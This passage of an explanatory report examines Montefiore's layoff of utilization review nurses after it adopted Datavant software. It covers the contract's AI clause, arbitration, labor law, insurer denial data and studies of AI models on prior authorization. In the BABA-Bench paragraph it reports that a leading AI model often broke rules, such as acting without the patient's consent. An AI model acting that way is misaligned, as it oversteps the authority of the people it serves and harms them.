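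All the evidence that Montefiore did not meet the union comes from the union's side. But Montefiore has not publicly claimed that it did, though it could easily answer the accusation by giving a date. The hospital's best evidence may be Marilyn Shuler's statement to Prism that a union representative told the nurses about the planned cuts on May 6, 22 days before the letters. If the representative had heard about the cuts from management, Montefiore could say that it had informed the union in good time and that the union was free to ask for talks. NYSNA would then have to show that it asked, or that the clause made management responsible for arranging the meeting. Even so, telling the union about the cuts would not be the same as discussing how to avoid them.

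The offer in the letters would not be enough either. In the text that the Bronx Times printed, the medical center promised to "work closely with you" to find out whether there were suitable positions. It was offering to talk with each nurse about where she might go next, on the assumption that her old job was ending. Shuler's complaint that the nurses did not get proper notice is a separate matter, because it depends on the contract's ordinary rules for layoffs, which would apply whether or not AI was involved.

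The public evidence gives NYSNA a fairly strong case that Montefiore did not hold the talks the clause describes, but a much weaker case that the clause applied.

### Talks without job protection

In February, three months before the layoff letters, Schreiber, a critic on the left, wrote that the clause at NewYork-Presbyterian did not prevent AI from eliminating nurses' jobs and offered "discussions" but "no concrete job protections". The World Socialist Web Site later argued that the Montefiore layoffs proved this. World Socialist Web Site's *1199SEIU seeks to impose sellout contract on 86,000 New York healthcare workers* (2026) makes the same complaint about a tentative agreement that 1199SEIU, a different union from NYSNA, reached in July.

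The critics are right about the wording. Neither the Montefiore nor the NewYork-Presbyterian extract requires the two sides to agree, gives the union a veto or keeps jobs in place during talks. "Meet and discuss" may even be weaker than "bargain", the term in federal labor law, and that law doesn't require either side to accept a proposal.

But the layoffs do not prove that the clause is worthless. If Montefiore ignored it, the clause's value depends partly on whether the hospital faces consequences, which is still undecided. Good-faith talks might also have achieved something. The union could have proposed that Montefiore shrink the department as nurses retired, which might have suited a group that included people with decades of service. It could have asked for a trial in which two or three nurses kept the complicated cases and the hospital compared the number of denials. It could also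 have raised Shuler's demand for a licensed nurse on the final review. Montefiore could still have listened, explained why it disagreed and gone ahead, because the clause can delay an employer that takes the talks seriously but cannot stop it.

The older protections in these contracts are no stronger. World Socialist Web Site (2025) quoted an anonymous NewYork-Presbyterian nurse after layoffs there that year. She said the contract's language on layoffs was 30 years old, and that the union had told members it could do little more than make sure they got one of the hospital's vacant jobs. They also could not strike until the contract expired. Montefiore offered its nurses similar or slightly weaker help, promising in its letters only to look for a suitable position. Montefiore's new contract runs through 2028, according to Gothamist. If it restricts strikes in the same way, as most union contracts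 do, the nurses cannot strike over these layoffs for another two years.

### How a grievance reaches an arbitrator

Under most union contracts, a grievance starts with a written complaint and goes through one or more meetings with increasingly senior managers. If the meetings do not settle it, the union decides whether to take it to arbitration. The two sides choose an arbitrator, usually someone with long experience in labor disputes, who holds a hearing and issues a written decision. The Montefiore grievance is a class action, so one decision could cover all 12 nurses.

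Courts rarely overturn arbitrators' decisions. In Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel (1960), the Supreme Court held that judges must enforce an arbitrator's award if it "draws its essence" from the contract, even if they would have read the contract differently. Under the same rule, an arbitrator can decide what the AI clause means but cannot add a ban on layoffs that the union and the hospital never agreed to.

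Arbitration can work well for nurses. The contracts that NYSNA won in 2023 let nurses seek money for shifts they work in understaffed units, and Mount Sinai has paid out millions of dollars, according to THE CITY's *Nurses’ union, Mount Sinai and Montefiore reach tentative agreement to end strike*. Those contracts set a staffing standard, so an arbitrator can count the nurses on a shift, and they provide for payment when there are too few. The Montefiore case is harder because the published parts of the AI clause contain no number to check and no penalty.

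Arbitration can take years. In August 2024, nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist Hospital took management to arbitration over understaffing in four units. Two years later, the hospital was still using legal maneuvers to delay the hearing, according to NYSNA (2026). The nurses' new contract, ratified on August 28, 2026, prevents the hospital from rejecting arbitrators, which the union says had held up grievances.

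A hospital may keep contesting a case after nurses win it. Schreiber reports that an arbitrator awarded NewYork-Presbyterian nurses about $400,000 for staffing violations in early 2026, and that the hospital appealed and refused to pay in the meantime. Becker's Hospital Review's *NewYork-Presbyterian pushes back on 2 legal wins for union* reports that the hospital had also petitioned against a staffing remedy under the previous contract, which NYSNA argued the contract allowed. These cases involve other hospitals and other contract clauses, and most of the accounts come from the union or from a site hostile to the hospitals. Still, they make it unsurprising that the Montefiore grievance was unresolved in December.

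### What the arbitrator could order

If NYSNA wins, the arbitrator will have to choose a remedy for the missed meeting. The costs below again assume that each nurse's pay and benefits total $200,000 a year.

| Possible order | Approximate cost to Montefiore |
|---|---|
| Meet the union now | Almost nothing |
| Pay the nurses for the time that proper talks would have taken, for example 45 days | $296,000 |
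| Pay them from July 12 until a later date, for example December 5 | $960,000, minus what they earned elsewhere |
| Give them their jobs back | $2.4 million a year, plus any back pay |

Montefiore would argue for one of the cheaper orders. It could say it would have cut the jobs even if it had held talks, so the nurses lost only the weeks the talks would have taken. NYSNA could reply that nobody can know how the talks would have gone, and that the hospital should not benefit from uncertainty it created by refusing to hold them. It could also argue that talks now would achieve little unless Montefiore first restored the department, because the hospital has already moved the work and has no reason to compromise.

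Arbitrators can order employers to reinstate workers, and sometimes do when a contract forbids outsourcing. Reinstatement is harder to justify when the contract required only a discussion. An arbitrator might order it temporarily, while the two sides hold the talks they should have held in the spring.

Forty-five days' pay is about an eighth of what Montefiore would save in a year on the same assumptions, before paying Datavant. If hospitals usually have to pay that much for skipping the meeting, they may decide it is worth skipping.

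### The duty to bargain over outsourcing

Montefiore may also have had a duty to bargain separate from the AI clause. The National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain with a union over pay, hours and other conditions of employment. Two Supreme Court cases largely determine whether that duty covers a decision to give union members' work to someone else.

In Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB (1964), a California manufacturer had replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees to save money. The Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained with the union first, because the contractor's employees were doing the same work in the same plant and the company had neither changed its basic operations nor invested new capital. It upheld an order to bring the work back in-house and reinstate the original workers with back pay.

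In First National Maintenance v. NLRB (1981), by contrast, the Court held that a cleaning company did not have to bargain over a purely economic decision to close part of its business. The company had given up a contract with a Brooklyn nursing home after a dispute over its fee, and dismissed its employees there. It did not plan to have anyone else do the work, and the union had no control over the fee. However, the company did have to bargain over the effects of the closure on its workers, "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". This bargaining can cover matters such as severance pay and help with finding other jobs.

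If Datavant's staff now choose the records that Montefiore's nurses used to choose, the case looks more like Fibreboard. Montefiore still seeks payment from insurers. If the hospital wanted to save on wages, the union could have offered other ways to save, and bargaining might have changed the outcome.

The hospital has a better argument if a machine does the work. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result in Fibreboard but wrote separately to limit it. He included investment in "labor-saving machinery" among the decisions that employers need not bargain over, even if people lose their jobs as a result. The majority did not adopt his list, but the Court drew on his opinion in 1981.

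To win under the AI clause, NYSNA has to show that AI caused the job losses, but under Fibreboard it would do better to show that Montefiore simply replaced its own employees with a contractor's. The evidence fits outsourcing better than AI, so the AI claim, which has attracted the publicity, may not be the union's strongest.

The outsourcing claim is weaker if the union gave up its right to bargain over outsourcing. Many contracts include a management rights clause that employers rely on to outsource work, and Montefiore's may have one. Even then, the hospital could owe bargaining over the effects of outsourcing. The usual minimum remedy for failing to bargain over effects is two weeks' pay, or roughly $92,000 for all 12 nurses at the assumed pay figure.

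Unions bring such claims to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the act. The NLRB's *Montefiore Medical Center* (2026) lists a charge filed on January 14, two days into the strike, alleging that the hospital had repudiated its obligations to the union. The agency approved a request to withdraw the charge on February 19, eight days after the nurses ratified their contract. The charge therefore cannot concern the layoffs. THE CITY reported that NYSNA had lodged more than a dozen complaints against the striking nurses' three employers, and this charge may have been one of them.

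Neither NYSNA's July statement nor the reports by Prism and the Bronx Times mention an NLRB charge over the layoffs, though unions can file charges without announcing them. The six-month deadline for filing generally starts when the union has clear notice of the final decision. Counting from the May 28 letters, it passed on November 28. If NYSNA didn't file by then, it probably can no longer challenge the decision at the NLRB. The agency often leaves a dispute to arbitration when the contract's own procedure could settle it, which may be why the union began with a grievance.

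### AI clauses in other contracts

Some other contracts would have suited the Montefiore nurses better than their own. Mount Sinai Hospital, whose nurses settled at the same time, agreed that AI will support nurses and that the hospital will notify the union before it rolls out new technology affecting their practice. Gothamist took this from a union fact sheet, so the contract may be worded more narrowly. As described, though, the duty to notify covers such technology whether or not it is AI, so it would matter much less whether Datavant's product counts as AI.

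The contract at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital went further by letting nurses review AI before the hospital introduces it. Pat Kane, NYSNA's executive director, called this a first for nurses' union contracts in New York State. A similar review would have given Montefiore's nurses a chance to ask what the Datavant tool was for while it was still new, though based on Kane's description, they could not have vetoed it.

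The August contract at Brooklyn Methodist also contains AI safeguards, including protection for nurses' clinical judgment, but NYSNA's summary does not mention jobs. *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) reported that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital had also secured AI protections in their new contract.

An employer can also use an AI clause to protect itself. In a memo with one of its unions, Harvard (2026) kept "sole discretion" over decisions about AI. The union may raise concerns in a joint committee. If AI directly affects working conditions, the university will discuss it and bargain over the effects only as far as the National Labor Relations Act requires. The union agreed to withdraw its proposal on AI. A second Harvard memo, apparently for a different group of employees, has almost the same wording.

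In the Harvard memo, the university promises to bargain over AI's effects only where the law already requires it. Montefiore went further than the law by agreeing to discuss how to avoid the job losses themselves, which comes closer to discussing whether to make the cuts at all.

The University of California must give its nurses' union at least 30 days' notice of any proposed subcontracting that would result in layoffs, whether or not AI is involved.

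| Employer | What it has to do | Would this have applied to the Datavant change? |
|---|---|---|
| Montefiore | Meet the union if AI reduces staffing | Only if the technology is AI and caused the cuts |
| Mount Sinai | Notify the union before introducing technology that affects nurses' practice | Probably, when the nurses' routine changed after the strike |
| Northwell South Shore | Let nurses review AI before introducing it | Only if the technology is AI, but well before any layoffs |
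| Harvard | Discuss AI that directly affects working conditions | Only if the technology is AI |
| University of California | Give 30 days' notice of subcontracting that leads to layoffs | Yes, if Montefiore outsourced the work |

Judging by the published extracts and summaries, none of these clauses prohibits an employer from laying people off because of AI. Even if one did, the union would still have to prove what the technology was and that it caused the layoffs. NYSNA could avoid having to prove either by bargaining for a guarantee that no nurse loses her job when the hospital brings in new technology or a contractor to do her work. Montefiore would probably want something substantial in return, such as lower raises.

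## Whether patients are put at risk

NYSNA's warning that patients may suffer depends on four things going wrong in turn:

1. The software, or the person using it, leaves out something important about a complicated patient.
2. The payer sees a weak case and denies coverage.
3. Nobody at the hospital contests the denial.
4. The patient goes without care or gets a bill.

In its press release, NYSNA gave two examples of the result: a missed diagnosis and a surgery that "never gets approved". At the July press conference, Marilyn Shuler warned that patients could "fall through the cracks". The Bronx Times quoted the nurses' side as predicting that "the complicated cases are the ones the machine will get wrong".

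Neither Montefiore nor the union has published figures on denials before and after the change, so the evidence comes from other hospitals, insurers' reports and tests of software. It indicates that payers often refuse coverage, that they often reverse the decision when someone objects, and that AI models have done badly in tests on complicated cases. The evidence that patients are put at risk is weaker, because when a payer refuses to pay for a hospital stay, the patient has usually had the care already, and the hospital loses the money.

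The union's two examples, a missed diagnosis and an operation that never gets approved, both concern care that has not happened yet. The missed diagnosis is less likely because utilization reviewers do not diagnose anyone, though it could happen if a payer refused to cover a scan and the patient never had it. The unapproved operation is a more realistic danger, provided the 12 nurses handled prior authorization. NYSNA says they made the case for "the care a doctor orders", which could include planned operations, but neither side has said how much of the department's work that was.

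### Who bears the cost of a denial

| When the payer refuses | What happens to the care | Who usually bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the care | The patient waits, gets something else or goes without | The patient |
| During a hospital stay | Treatment usually continues, but a move to a nursing facility may fall through | The hospital for the extra days, the patient for the lost place |
| After discharge | The patient has already had it | Usually the hospital, sometimes the patient |

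In the invented heart failure case, for example, the patient got treatment either way, and only the hospital's payment was at stake. Hospitals' contracts with insurers usually stop them from passing such a loss on to the patient.

*Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, however, found that more than two-thirds of denied claims for preventive care, such as contraception and mental health screening, were never resubmitted by doctors. Unless the doctors wrote off the money, their patients may have paid for services that are free by law. Patients with lower incomes had more denials. A hospital has more reason to pursue payment for a $6,000 stay than a doctor's office has to pursue payment for a screening test.

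Patients can also be harmed indirectly. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, note that several large health systems have left insurers' networks during contract disputes, citing high denial rates, and that denials discourage doctors from accepting Medicaid. A hospital that loses revenue also has less to spend on care. These effects are real but slow, and it would be very hard to trace any of them to the layoff of 12 nurses.

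The nurses' work probably affected care most directly when a patient was ready to leave the hospital but not to go home. Many patients need a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and Medicare Advantage plans usually have to approve it first. The federal health department's inspector general examined the decisions of 19 Medicare Advantage organizations in June 2024. The organizations denied 12 percent of requests for nursing facilities, with rates ranging from 0.4 to 23 percent among individual insurers, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). Patients or providers appealed only 18 percent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed.

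The inspector general concluded that some patients had at first been "denied medically necessary care" and was concerned about denials that nobody appealed, according to AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. In these cases, the full chain of events the union describes can happen within a few days. If nobody objects, the patient may go home without rehabilitation or wait in a hospital bed. The 12 nurses may have had some part in requests for rehabilitation, or Montefiore may have left those requests to case managers or social workers.

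### How often payers refuse and how often they give way

The table combines figures from three sources. The prior authorization figures come from *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis of the largest insurers by KFF, a health policy research organization. The inpatient claims figures come from Weinreb and Landon, who used a database covering more than 150 health plans. The last row comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), which covers plans that people buy for themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov.

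| What the payer was deciding | Type of payer | Denied at first | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization, 2025 | Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% of appeals |
| | Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% of appeals |
| | HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 43% of appeals |
| Inpatient claims, 2019 | Medicare Advantage | 20.0% | 58.5% of denials |
| | Medicaid managed care | 14.4% | 65.1% of denials |
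| | Commercial insurers | 14.9% | 72.8% of denials |
| Claims of all kinds after care, 2024 | HealthCare.gov plans | 19% | 34% of appeals |

An earlier KFF analysis, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), put Medicare Advantage denials at 7.7 percent. KFF calculated that figure differently from the 12 percent for 2025, so the two don't show that denials rose by half in a year. The 2024 figure counts every request equally, while the 2025 figure gives more weight to insurers with more members. Insurers that require approval for fewer services tend to deny a larger share of requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth made one decision per member and denied 12.8 percent, while Elevance made three and denied 4.2 percent.

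Reversals on appeal do not prove that the payer was wrong at first. People tend to appeal their best cases, and KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. If so, either a careful nurse or good software could have prevented the omission. Medicare Advantage plans also have a reason to reconsider denials, because any they uphold go automatically to an independent reviewer.

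Appeal rates vary widely. Patients or providers appealed 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage's prior authorization denials in 2024, and consumers appealed fewer than 1 percent of the claims that HealthCare.gov plans denied. Hospitals challenge denials much more often when their own payment is at stake. Medicare Advantage plans eventually paid 58.5 percent, by value, of the inpatient claims they had denied, so hospitals must have challenged at least that share. Weinreb and Landon count any resubmission as an appeal, so some of these challenges may only have corrected a misspelled name. More recent figures from the consulting firm Kodiak Solutions show a similar pattern. Among its clients in 2025, commercial insurers initially denied 21 percent of inpatient claims but ultimately refused only 3 percent, according to employercoverage's *Insurance denial rates increased in 2025*.

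Hospitals recover this money because they have staff who pursue it. Losing 12 experienced reviewers would therefore make the third step of the union's chain, in which nobody contests the denial, the most likely one.

When a New York insurer upholds its own denial, the patient or doctor can appeal to independent medical experts. These experts overturned the denial in 46.7 percent of the 51,394 cases closed between May 2019 and December 2025, according to MHANYS's *huge rates of insurance denials get overturned by independent review experts*, a report on research by Joseph Dov Bruch and colleagues. The share rose from 38 percent in 2019 to almost 53 percent in 2025, Healthcare Dive reported, and ranged from about 36 percent for one insurer to 85 percent for another. These figures include only people who had already lost at least once and kept going, so they are of little use for judging ordinary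 denials. But a New York hospital that gives up after the insurer's second refusal may be dropping cases it would win about half the time.

### Why a Bronx hospital may have more to lose

Weinreb and Landon also compared safety-net hospitals, which they defined as the fifth of hospitals with the highest share of low-income patients, with all other hospitals. Payers first denied 18.3 percent of safety-net hospitals' inpatient claims by value, compared with 14.7 percent at other hospitals. Safety-net hospitals also recovered less of the denied money, 64.0 percent compared with 70.7 percent. In the end, they lost 6.6 percent of the value of their claims, while other hospitals lost 4.3 percent. The difference hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the mix of insurers. Montefiore treats many Medicaid patients and would probably count as a safety-net hospital under this definition.

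One possible reason is that poorer hospitals can't afford enough staff to prepare claims and fight denials, so they lose revenue and can afford even fewer. If so, cuts like Montefiore's keep the cycle going. But Weinreb and Landon offer three other explanations that would have little to do with review nurses: weak bargaining power with insurers, patients who often change coverage, and differences in how the hospitals bill or treat. Their data do not include the reasons for denials, so they could not tell which explanation is right.

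Payers deny many claims for reasons that a nurse's clinical knowledge would not have affected. Of the reasons HealthCare.gov plans gave for denying claims in 2024, 25 percent were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and only 5 percent concerned medical necessity. Those figures include doctor visits and prescriptions, and medical necessity probably accounts for a larger share of denials for hospital stays, as it did in the survey that The Hospitalist cited.

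### What tests of AI models have found

Nobody has published a test of Datavant's product on the work the 12 nurses did. It seems most likely that a clerk picks the pages and ordinary software sends them. If so, the danger is that the clerk doesn't know which pages matter, and research on AI models is mostly irrelevant. That research becomes relevant if the union is right about what the software is, or if Montefiore adds AI features later.

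The best-known academic work on the subject is *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), published in Health Affairs in January and the basis for the Stanford policy brief. It is closer to an ethical review than a test of how often the tools were right, although BenefitsPRO (2026) described it as an evaluation of 21 AI tools. According to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, the article draws on existing research and on the team's assessments of tools that Stanford's own hospitals were considering or using. In the brief, Mello and colleagues write that concrete evidence of how well such tools work "remains scarce".

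Studies of related tasks provide some of the missing evidence. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are good at finding a particular fact in a chart. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), a model read the admission histories of 2,087 patients at 13 hospitals to find those who had recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility. It found at least 96 percent of them and correctly ruled out at least 93 percent of the rest. It also found mistakes that human reviewers had made.

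Results are more mixed when the model has to apply criteria. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on whether patients had a surgical infection as defined by national rules. It missed none of the infections but wrongly flagged about three in ten patients who did not have one. This can still be worthwhile if a person checks everything the model flags, and the hospital cut its manual screening by 66 percent. Without that check, the false alarms would have gone into the records.

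The most relevant result for the union's argument comes from South Korea. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* gave six models the national insurer's rules on cancer drugs and 222 cases validated by three cancer specialists and a utilization review nurse. For each case, the models had to choose one of three answers: the insurer should cover the drug, it should not, or there was too little information to decide. Overall, they were right in 77.9 to 88.7 percent of cases. They correctly classified 86.5 to 98.6 percent of the cases that contained the necessary facts, but only 44.6 to 70.3 percent of those with missing information.

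The hospital's argument would have failed because of the same weakness in the heart failure case, where Wednesday's update was accurate but left out the important evidence.

Models write persuasive letters when someone gives them the facts. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on 45 scenarios that doctors had validated. The models scored above 97 percent on average and invented no clinical facts, but their letters lacked six kinds of administrative information that would have to come from other systems. *Completeness and Quality of Neurology Referral Letters* tested AI letters referring patients to neurologists and found gaps in 36 of 50, mostly in the patient's history and physical examination. The letters were well written, which may make the gaps harder to notice.

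Two benchmarks from 2026 test cases from beginning to end, which is much closer to the nurses' job. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in a simulation of the software that hospitals and insurers use, with a handbook of 1,290 documents. An agent acting for the hospital had to check coverage, gather evidence, submit the prior authorization request, and deal with questions, calls between doctors and appeals. The best of 30 combinations of model and software completed 28.0 percent of the 75 tasks. The best scores were 29.3 percent on the hospital's prior authorization tasks and 41.3 percent on the insurer's reviews.

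*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 AI models on 47 simulated cases, running each model three times per case. The cases were built from the records of real patient advocates, who help patients get care that a doctor has recommended. The most successful model, Claude Opus 5, got the patient everything needed in 81.6 percent of its runs, but in many of these it broke a rule, for instance by acting without the patient's consent. It succeeded without breaking any rules in 52.5 percent of its runs, and in only 29.0 percent on the hardest cases.

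The researchers then gave two weaker models a correct plan for each case. One model's score rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent and the other's from 44.0 to 97.2 percent. These models could carry out a procedure but often could not work out which one the case required. This supports the nurses' claim that complicated cases are the ones that go wrong. It also supports a division of labor close to the one Shuler proposed, in which a nurse directs the difficult cases and software carries out the steps.

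Neither benchmark measures how many real patients would lose coverage. An agent fails a task if it fails any of several checks, so it could get approval and still fail the task. The companies Actava AI and Baba led the two projects, and both published results for AI models without a comparable score for nurses. The models also change quickly. The best performer in χ-Bench in May was Claude Opus 4.6, and by November Vasudevan and colleagues were testing Opus 5.

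### How software could help patients

A hospital that sends complete records quickly should get fewer denials for missing documents, and its patients should wait less. Mello and colleagues see three good uses for AI in this work: approving requests that plainly meet the rules, helping hospitals submit complete requests, and helping them appeal denials. In 2025 the large insurers that KFF studied typically answered a standard prior authorization request in about a day. If a patient still waits a week, the hospital may be spending much of that time collecting records, which Datavant's software is meant to speed up.

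Software could also make more appeals worthwhile. Weinreb and Landon cite research that put the cost of appealing at roughly half the revenue in dispute, which explains why hospitals let many denials go. If a program drafted the letter and a doctor needed ten minutes to check it, a hospital could afford to contest smaller amounts. More patients would then have their denials appealed than when 12 nurses had to choose which cases were worth their time. But nobody has described the Montefiore tool as drafting appeals, so this benefit is hypothetical there.

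Nurses and other reviewers make mistakes too. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* tested a model that filled in research forms from cancer doctors' notes. The model's entries matched the existing records about 84 percent of the time, but when the researchers checked by hand, about 7.5 percent of the existing entries were wrong. A fair test of Montefiore's new arrangement would compare it with what 12 busy nurses at three campuses achieved, including the blood tests they overlooked and the denials they had no time to fight.

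The companies that sell such tools, including Optum and Datavant, mostly report time saved. Even if their figures are accurate, they do not show that more patients got the care they needed, because a department can send records quickly even when the records are incomplete.

### Overreliance and loss of skill

Most proposals for using AI safely in this work keep a person in charge of the final check, as Shuler's does. That protects patients only if the person still looks for mistakes. Mello and colleagues warn that an insurer's reviewer may defer to an AI summary. A hospital clerk could just as easily send a program's list of pages without checking it.

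Experiments in other fields suggest that the worry is justified. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from about 82 to 46 percent. If experience also helps people resist bad suggestions when they read charts for insurers, a hospital takes a larger risk by giving the software to newcomers than to nurses with decades of practice.

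Clinicians who use AI may also lose skills. Joe-Ann Fergus, who leads the Massachusetts Nurses Association, told Prism that newer clinicians with early exposure to AI run a higher risk of "deskilling", and asked what will happen when the system goes down and nobody can read the images. She gave no figures, but a study from Poland supports her concern. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centers before and after the centers introduced AI to help spot growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop.

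*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opens with a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She spends much of her night shift looking for errors in AI-written summaries of patients' charts. Because she is a composite, her story doesn't show how common this is, but it illustrates why a hospital can't assume that a final human check adds no work.

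If the nurses have left the work, then on July 12 Montefiore lost all at once their knowledge of what evidence each insurer's reviewers want. The physician advisers may know some of it, but a new team would need time to learn the rest, which would make it expensive for Montefiore to reverse the decision if denials went up.

### AI on the insurers' side

Montefiore's patients can encounter AI through their insurers, whether or not the hospital uses any. A 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners found that 84 percent of 93 large insurers in 16 states used AI or machine learning for some purpose, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*. Mello and colleagues report from the same survey that 37 percent used it for prior authorization and 56 percent for managing the use of care more broadly. Fewer than a quarter told doctors and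 hospitals when they had used it.

Many of these uses, such as approving a routine request in seconds, may do no harm. The concern is that AI makes it easier to question more claims, and that a system trained on an insurer's past decisions will repeat the bad ones. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Michelle Mello said that AI could "replicate a bad human system", although her team also found "real positives alongside the risks". A hospital that stops contesting denials could also attract more of them if an insurer's software uses past outcomes to predict which denials will stand.

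Hospitals have responded to insurers' AI with their own. *The AI Arms Race* (Pennic, 2026) reported a warning from the health technology institute PHTI that such "bot wars" are raising medical costs. This competition may have left Montefiore little choice but to automate, since nurses sending records by hand would struggle to keep up with an insurer that can review thousands of charts overnight. But insurers' use of AI is equally a reason to keep people who can recognize a bad denial and argue against it.

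In the American Medical Association's survey of 1,000 physicians in December 2024, 61 percent feared that insurers' AI was increasing denials, and more than a quarter said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. The association campaigns against prior authorization, and its survey measured doctors' beliefs rather than investigating cases. Its surveys are also the usual source for estimates of the prior authorization workload, which Vasudevan and colleagues put at about 13 hours of physician and staff time a week. If Montefiore's doctors took over the nurses' disputes with insurers, they did so on top of this existing work.

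Weinreb and Landon note that several class actions accuse national insurers of using algorithms to deny claims wrongfully. In one of the main cases, Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth, filed in Minnesota in 2023, families allege that the insurer relied on a program called nH Predict to end coverage of nursing facility stays, so that patients had to leave or pay for themselves. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed some of the claims but let the families pursue others for breach of contract.

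In Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, filed in California the same year, patients allege that the insurer's doctors signed off on batches of denials without opening the files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Those patients had already had their tests and were left to pay for them. Cigna says its system is a simple way of matching codes, not AI. Montefiore's managers reportedly said much the same of Datavant.

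The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, and treats this as the program's error rate. But it also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, and they are unlikely to be typical. Both lawsuits also concern software that insurers used in refusing coverage. Montefiore's software helps request coverage, so a mistake would cost the hospital money rather than save it money. Montefiore therefore has a reason to fix mistakes, which an insurer might not.

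### An illustration with 10,000 reviews a year

The figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to show which step matters most. In it, Montefiore's department handles 10,000 reviews a year, and payers deny 10 percent of them. The nurses contest 80 percent of the denials and win 80 percent of those, so they recover 64 percent of all denials by number. Weinreb and Landon found the same share by value at safety-net hospitals. Without the nurses, the hospital contests 60 percent of the denials and wins 70 percent of those. The last two columns differ only in how well the new system prepares the first submission.

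| | With the nurses | Without them, weaker submissions | Without them, better submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial rate | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Contested | 800 | 720 | 480 |
| Reversed | 640 | 504 | 336 |
| Still denied | 360 | 696 | 464 |

If submissions get worse, the number of lost cases nearly doubles, from 360 to 696, mostly because of weaker appeals. Weaker appeals alone would add 220 lost cases, even if denials stayed at 10 percent. A rise in denials to 12 percent would add only 72 if the nurses stayed to fight them.

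The last column shows that even if better software cut denials by a fifth, the hospital would still lose 104 more cases than it did with the nurses. The denial rate would have to fall to about 6.2 percent to make up for the weaker appeals. But if doctors or other staff contested denials as well as the nurses had, an 8 percent denial rate would leave only 288 lost cases, and both the hospital and its patients would be better off.

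Most of the 336 additional losses in the middle column would be disputes over payment. If one in ten concerned care that the patient had not yet received, about 34 patients a year would go without it, find another way to get it or pay for it themselves. That is a small share of Montefiore's patients, but the consequences for some of the 34 could be serious.

At $3,089 a case, the amount at stake in the heart failure example, the hospital would lose about $1.04 million. This is less than the assumed saving of $2.4 million a year, so the hospital could still save money, depending on what it pays Datavant. But 10,000 reviews is probably too low for a department of 12, since that is fewer than four per nurse per working day. With 25,000 reviews and the same rates, the loss would be about $2.6 million, more than the assumed saving.

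### The Montefiore figures that would replace the assumptions

Montefiore almost certainly has most of the necessary numbers, because it needs them to get paid.

| Assumption | What would replace it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 reviews a year | The number of cases the department handled, by payer |
| Denials rising from 10% to 12% | First denials each month, with the payer's reason |
| 80% or 60% contested | Requests to reconsider, calls between doctors and written appeals |
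| 80% or 70% won | The result of each challenge and who made it |
| One in ten affecting care | Denied or delayed operations and nursing facility places, and bills sent to patients |

Comparing three periods could help separate the effect of the Datavant tool from the effect of losing the nurses. Before the strike, the nurses worked without the tool. They worked with it from soon after their return in February until July, and after July 12 the hospital had the tool but not the nurses. If denials changed in the spring, the likely cause would be the tool or the backlog from the strike. If the hospital started losing more cases only after July, the nurses' absence would be the better explanation.

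Insurers also change their policies, so Montefiore's results would need to be compared with those of another New York hospital that kept its review nurses and deals with the same insurers. Appeals can take months, so many appeals of denials from the first weeks after the layoffs may still have been undecided in December. The number of denials the hospital never contested would be available sooner and bears most directly on the union's warning that complicated cases "may be dropped".

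## Whether patient records are less safe

NYSNA said that Datavant has a history of data breaches and two partnerships with Palantir, whose software US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people to deport. The breaches did happen, and the partnerships probably exist, but they are most likely federal research projects with no visible connection to Datavant's work for Montefiore.

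### The 2024 email breach

In May 2024 an employee of Ciox Health, which does business as Datavant Group, responded to a phishing email, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Datavant Group to Pay $900,000 to Settle Class Action Data Breach Lawsuit*. The intruder had access to the employee's email account on May 8 and 9. Files in the account included names, addresses, dates of birth, Social Security numbers, financial account details, driver's license and passport numbers, and health information. It is unclear whether the intruder opened them. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses the phrase "potentially accessed".

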